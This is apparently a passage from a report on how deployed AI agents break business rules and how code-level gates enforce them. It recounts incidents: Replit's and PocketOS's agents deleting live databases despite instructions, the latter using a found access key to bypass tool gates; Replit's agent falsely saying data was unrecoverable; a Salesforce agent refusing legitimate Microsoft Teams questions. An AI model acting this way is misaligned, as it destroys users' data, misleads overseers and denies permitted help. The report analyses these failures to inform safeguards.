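O'Leary's letter doesn't mention applying the new criteria to accounts that OpenAI had already reviewed. Osman (2026) reported in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that the minister asked the company in March to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year. A company that lowers a refund limit can recheck old requests in minutes by running them through the new table, but OpenAI's reviewers would have to read the conversations again.

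OpenAI also promised a direct point of contact with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. Its existing system had missed a second account, which the company found after the police released the suspect's name.

*B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026) reports that British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026, arguing that "one telephone call to the RCMP", Canada's national police force, "could have prevented the tragedy". This is a claim about c in the formula, the chance that a referral would have stopped the attack, which depends on what the police would have done with the information.

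A lower threshold also exposes more people to mistaken referrals. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). One case the company cited to support its policy involved a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. The authorities held him for 54 days. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages. If so, they had to judge the escalated conversation without ChatGPT's replies.

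OpenAI gave no earlier figures for comparison and didn't say how many referrals led to charges. It plans to publish its first regular safety report in early 2027. To judge the new threshold, outsiders would need to know how many referrals were mistaken and how many users became violent after reviewers decided not to refer them.

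## Failures reported from deployed systems

In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI's reviewers applied the rule they had, and the dispute was about the rule's threshold. In most other reported failures, people agree on what should have happened, but the agent did something else. The table lists eight cases by date.

| System | Date | What went wrong | Could a check for gaps and conflicts have caught it? |
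| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Air Canada's chatbot | November 2022 | gave a different refund rule from the airline's webpage | yes, if one table held both rules |
| Salesforce's help agent | from late 2024 | refused questions about Microsoft Teams | no |
| Salesforce's refund agent, in a test | early 2025 | accepted a claim as proof of identity | no |
| Replit's coding agent | July 2025 | deleted a live database during a freeze | no |
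| Vivint's support agent | reported in late 2025 | skipped customer surveys | no |
| PocketOS's coding agent | April 2026 | deleted a live database | no |
| Instagram's account-recovery tool | April to May 2026 | sent password links to strangers | possibly |
| A car dealer's chatbot | June 2026 | made an offer that the dealer revoked | unclear |

Checking the rules might have caught two of the eight failures. In five cases, including Instagram's, the main thing missing was code outside the model that reliably enforced the rule.

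### Rules that existed only as instructions

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from Replit, a company whose tools build software from plain-language requests. The project was under a freeze, and the agent had been explicitly told not to proceed without human approval. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent still deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. It then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it by hand.

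The decision table for this rule needs only two inputs, whether a freeze is on and whether the command changes live data. Checking the table would have made no difference, because apparently no code enforced the freeze. Replit's main remedy was to separate the live database from the development database. It also improved its tools for restoring data and began work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

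PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, had a similar failure in April 2026. Its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, had a problem with login credentials during a routine task in a test environment. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the agent's instructions prohibited destructive or irreversible commands unless somebody explicitly asked for one. The agent deleted the live database anyway. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

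According to the Australian Computer Society, PocketOS founder Jeremy Crane argued that Cursor's safeguards and his company's written rules had "failed simultaneously". A gate on the agent's usual tools might not have helped either, because the agent used an access key it found on the user's machine to send the deletion request directly to Railway. Railway hosted the database, and only it could have checked every such request.

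Vivint, a home-security company, had a milder problem with Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for customer-service agents, which it uses to support 2.5 million customers. Vivint told its agent to send a satisfaction survey after every conversation, but sometimes the agent didn't, according to an account reposted by Longport. The Information first reported the case.

Vivint's rule has no conditions, so its decision table would be a single row and would always be complete. A gate couldn't enforce the rule, because a gate can block a call but can't make one the agent has omitted. Vivint and Salesforce instead added a trigger, code that sends the survey every time. In *What the “Salesforce Capitulated on LLMs” crowd reveals about the chatbot fallacy*, Muralidhar Krishnaprasad, Agentforce's chief technology officer, compares such steps to the ones databases run automatically before or after a change.

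Krishnaprasad also said that models begin to omit instructions when they have more than eight. He was describing 2025 models, and newer ones may handle more. But Hong and colleagues counted 51 requirements in the τ²-bench policies, so even a model with a much higher limit could omit some.

### Facts that the model decided

Mui's *Building Enterprise AI Agents That Are Both Autonomous and Reliable* describes a refund agent that Salesforce's engineers tested in early 2025. The agent relied on a language model to decide whether a customer had proved their identity. It accepted a tester's unsupported claim as proof and prepared to issue the refund. No one lost money because this was a test.

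The repaired refund table would have made the same mistake on refunds of up to $100 if the model had supplied its identity input.

Salesforce changed the source of that input. Its software now divides the refund process into stages, and the agent can't reach the refund stage until a verification function has returned success. The model still has some freedom within each stage. Mui judges each step by how much it can depend on interpretation. Deciding whether a customer is verified should involve none, but the model can have almost complete freedom in how it politely asks for an order number.

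The new version of Agentforce became generally available in February 2026. A Salesforce guide illustrates it with a bank transfer, in which code checks the accounts, the amount and the transfer limit, then sets a variable called `validation_passed`. Until that variable is true, the platform leaves the transfer tool off the list of tools the model receives. An empty value counts as false, so the tool stays hidden if a check returns nothing. The model therefore can't make the call, whereas most of the gates in the experiments above reject a call after the model proposes it.

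The guide warns developers never to let the model set such a variable, because the gate would then depend on the model again. It also describes two ways in which fixed steps can fail:

- If an action shows its result directly to the customer, the platform skips any steps that the developer placed after the model's reply. Salesforce recommends moving essential steps to the start of the next stage.
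- A tool remains available after the agent has used it unless code closes the gate, so the agent may call it repeatedly. In a refund system, this could mean paying twice. A second variable that records the first call can prevent it.

Checking the rows of a table would reveal neither problem, because both concern when the software applies the rules.

The transfer example also contains a questionable policy. If the amount is over the limit, the agent offers to transfer the maximum, split the sum into several transfers, or refer the customer to support. Splitting may be fine if the limit is only technical, but it defeats the purpose if the bank wants a person to examine large transfers. To detect split transfers, a table would need an input for the customer's recent total, as with the three $100 refunds.

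A model can also misread a request and act too cautiously. Salesforce's help-site agent transfers customers to staff when they ask for a person. Salesforce's *When AI Agents Join the Customer Support Team* reports that the agent misread questions about the company's "live chat" service as requests for a human. The transfer rule was sensible, but the agent transferred customers it was supposed to help.

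Salesforce's move to fixed steps led to a public argument about whether the company had lost faith in language models. The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models* quotes marketing executive Sanjna Parulekar as saying that "we all had more confidence in LLMs a year ago", and reports that a spokesperson denied the company was backtracking. Madhav Thattai, the chief operating officer of Salesforce AI, gave a more specific reason when he told Morgan in *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?* that 90% consistency isn't good enough in finance or healthcare. That is a reason to enforce identity checks in code even if models keep improving, since a bank gains nothing from leaving them to a model's interpretation.

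### A missing check at Instagram

Instagram's AI-assisted recovery tool can email a password reset link to people who are locked out of their accounts. The system was supposed to verify that the email address belonged to the account. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, explains that a bug prevented this check from working properly. People received reset links for accounts they didn't own, and could log in if the owner hadn't enabled two-factor authentication.

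The breach began on 17 April 2026 and affected 20,225 people, according to the Maine Attorney General. Meta discovered it on 31 May, more than six weeks later. In the letter, Meta calls its count of 37 affected users in Nebraska an upper bound, because the rightful owners may have logged in to some of those accounts.

Meta disabled the tool on the day it discovered the problem and cancelled the outstanding links. It also required affected users to authenticate again and reset their passwords. It planned to repair the check before relaunching the tool, and it began reviewing similar recovery systems.

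According to the letter, the AI tool worked as intended and the bug was in "a separate code path". Meta doesn't explain whether the code lacked a rule for an unfamiliar address or had one that failed to run.

If the rule was missing, a completeness check could have found the gap. But if a correct rule existed and this path bypassed it, the table would have passed the check and the reset links would still have gone out. Meta would then have needed to route every password reset through the code that enforces the rule. A test using an address not linked to the account would probably have exposed either fault.

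### Two rules for deleting the same data

The PocketOS deletion also exposed an inconsistency between two of Railway's rules. Customers who deleted storage through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to reverse the deletion. The agent used the API, where deletions took effect immediately, as Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* on Railway's blog.

Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to the API. It also added a delay before deleting backups.

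A conflict check would probably have missed this disagreement. Suppose Railway had written both rules in one table:

| Row | Source of the request | Action | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | dashboard | delete storage | delete after 48 hours |
| 2 | API | delete storage | delete immediately |

The rows apply to different configurations, so they don't conflict, and together they cover both sources. A checker could find the problem only if somebody added the assertion that the source must not affect how a deletion works. But Railway's engineers might have considered the difference intentional, since customers' automated scripts had long relied on the API to carry out commands immediately.

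The access key was another weakness because it gave the agent control of the customer's whole account, although Railway also offered keys limited to a single project. Abdelwahab concedes that the company's interface didn't make the right choice obvious. A narrower key could have protected the live database even with the old deletion rule, if the test environment had used a separate key.

Old documents can cause similar disagreements. When a customer asked about a recent software update, Salesforce's help agent referred to release notes from 2018. Salesforce blamed too many overlapping articles and deleted any that nobody had used for a year. That may suit release notes, but it would be risky for policy documents, because a rule about refunds to a dead customer's family could go unused for a year and still be the only one that covers the next such case.

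### Promises to customers

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the webpage linked in its answer excluded applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for a total of C$1,630.36, and Air Canada later refused to refund the difference.

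In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, found that the airline was responsible for its chatbot as well as its webpages, and that customers didn't have to check one against the other. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, which included C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

The two statements form a clear conflict if somebody puts them in the same table.

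| Source | Travel completed | Days since ticket issue | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| chatbot | any | 90 or fewer | accept the application |
| webpage | yes | any | refuse the application |

A checker would report that customers who have finished travelling and apply within 90 days match both rows. The airline could then decide which rule it wanted and use it in both places. The table would also need to define completed travel, because Moffatt first applied on 17 November, after flying to Toronto but the day before flying home.

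Nobody can enter a rule in a decision table beforehand if a chatbot invents it during a conversation. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and *A Word of Caution*, a note on the case by the law firm McMillan, points out that it may not have used AI. If the chatbot used a fixed script, comparing the script with the webpage would have revealed the error. If it used a language model, the airline would have had to control or check the chatbot's actual answers.

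A gate on refunds wouldn't have prevented the harm, because Moffatt had already relied on the chatbot and bought the tickets by the time Air Canada's staff enforced the webpage's rule. A response template that repeated the webpage's text on the fare rules would have given customers one consistent answer. In February 2023, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and told Moffatt that the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot.

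*AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* (Hughes, June 2026) reported that a car dealer withdrew its chatbot's offer to buy back a car because the offer was too good. If code calculated the price and inserted it into a fixed message, the model couldn't choose the amount, but the dealer would still need a rule for when to make an offer.

PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes chatbots that fill gaps with invented answers that sound like policy, which businesses then have to pay for. A model may do this when a company's written rules don't cover a case, so the company has another reason to look for gaps in them. A decision table can send such cases to staff instead, but the software has to consult the table before the agent replies, not only before it makes a payment.

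### Rules that blocked legitimate work

Salesforce introduced its help-site agent in autumn 2024, at first to 10% of logged-in users. Staff read the first week's fewer than 150 conversations by hand. In one early conversation, the agent recommended a competitor's product, so the team told it not to discuss competitors. The agent then refused to help a customer connect Salesforce's software to Microsoft Teams, because Microsoft is a competitor.

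The team replaced the ban with an instruction to "act in the best interest of Salesforce". This lets the agent answer the question about Teams but makes its behaviour harder to predict. Salesforce doesn't report how often the agent recommended competitors after the change.

A completeness check wouldn't have detected the fault in the original rule. A table with the single input "mentions a competitor" could have a row for "yes" and a row for "no" and still refuse every question about Teams. The table would need another input for what the customer wants, such as advice on which product to buy or help connecting two products. A model would have to infer that input from the conversation.

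The ban was an instruction in ordinary language, so this case is only indirect evidence about rules in code. Mui does report that fixed decision trees fail when customers phrase requests in ways the designers didn't expect. Salesforce therefore relaxed control over conversation while tightening it over identity checks and refunds. Staff can correct a bad answer about Teams, although it wastes the customer's time, but they may be unable to recover a refund paid to an impostor.

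Users can also switch off controls, as many did with Claude Code's permission prompts. A refund agent's operator might switch off a gate that blocked too many genuine customers. If the operator logged the reason for each block and reviewed a sample, it could correct the faulty row and leave the other rules in force.

### How far to trust the reports

These cases became public because somebody complained, investigated or had to notify the authorities. Lemkin and Crane described their losses on social media, Moffatt brought a legal claim, and Meta reported its breach to state attorneys general. A customer whose refund request should have gone to staff has no reason to complain if the agent grants it. Silent violations were common in the benchmark experiments, so their absence from news reports doesn't show that they are rare in practice.

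Many of the published remedies come from companies that sell them. The Decoder reported that Agentforce was on track for more than $500 million in annual sales, and Abdelwahab also promotes Railway's own tools for agents in an account of the PocketOS deletion. Prisma, which makes database software, now refuses the most destructive commands from agents it detects until a human consents, but it argues that this isn't enough and recommends the next version of its product. Neither Mui nor Abdelwahab gives counts of failures before and after these changes, though the changes may all be sensible.

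Early accounts can also be wrong about the harm. *Computing* reported that PocketOS had lost its backups as well as its database, and the machine-written summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes "significant data loss". According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and the customer got all its data back.

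An agent's explanation of its own mistake is even weaker evidence. Fortune reports that Replit's agent attributed the deletion partly to panic. The same agent had wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't recover the data. A model produces such explanations when questioned afterwards, and they may not describe what caused its actions.

The reports also can't show how often agents fail, because they rarely include the number of conversations that went well. By mid-2025, Salesforce's help agent was handling 45,000 conversations a week. One serious error per 1,000 conversations would mean 45 a week, but a handful of published anecdotes could be consistent with a much higher or lower rate.

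Successful controls attract even less attention. One exception from May 2026 became public only because a customer thought the control had failed. In *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*, Railway user danniel-porto reported that the company's agent had erased a database with no backup. Railway's support bot replied that the user's screenshots showed the deletion as "Discarded". The agent had proposed the deletion, but Railway's software had held it for review and never applied it.
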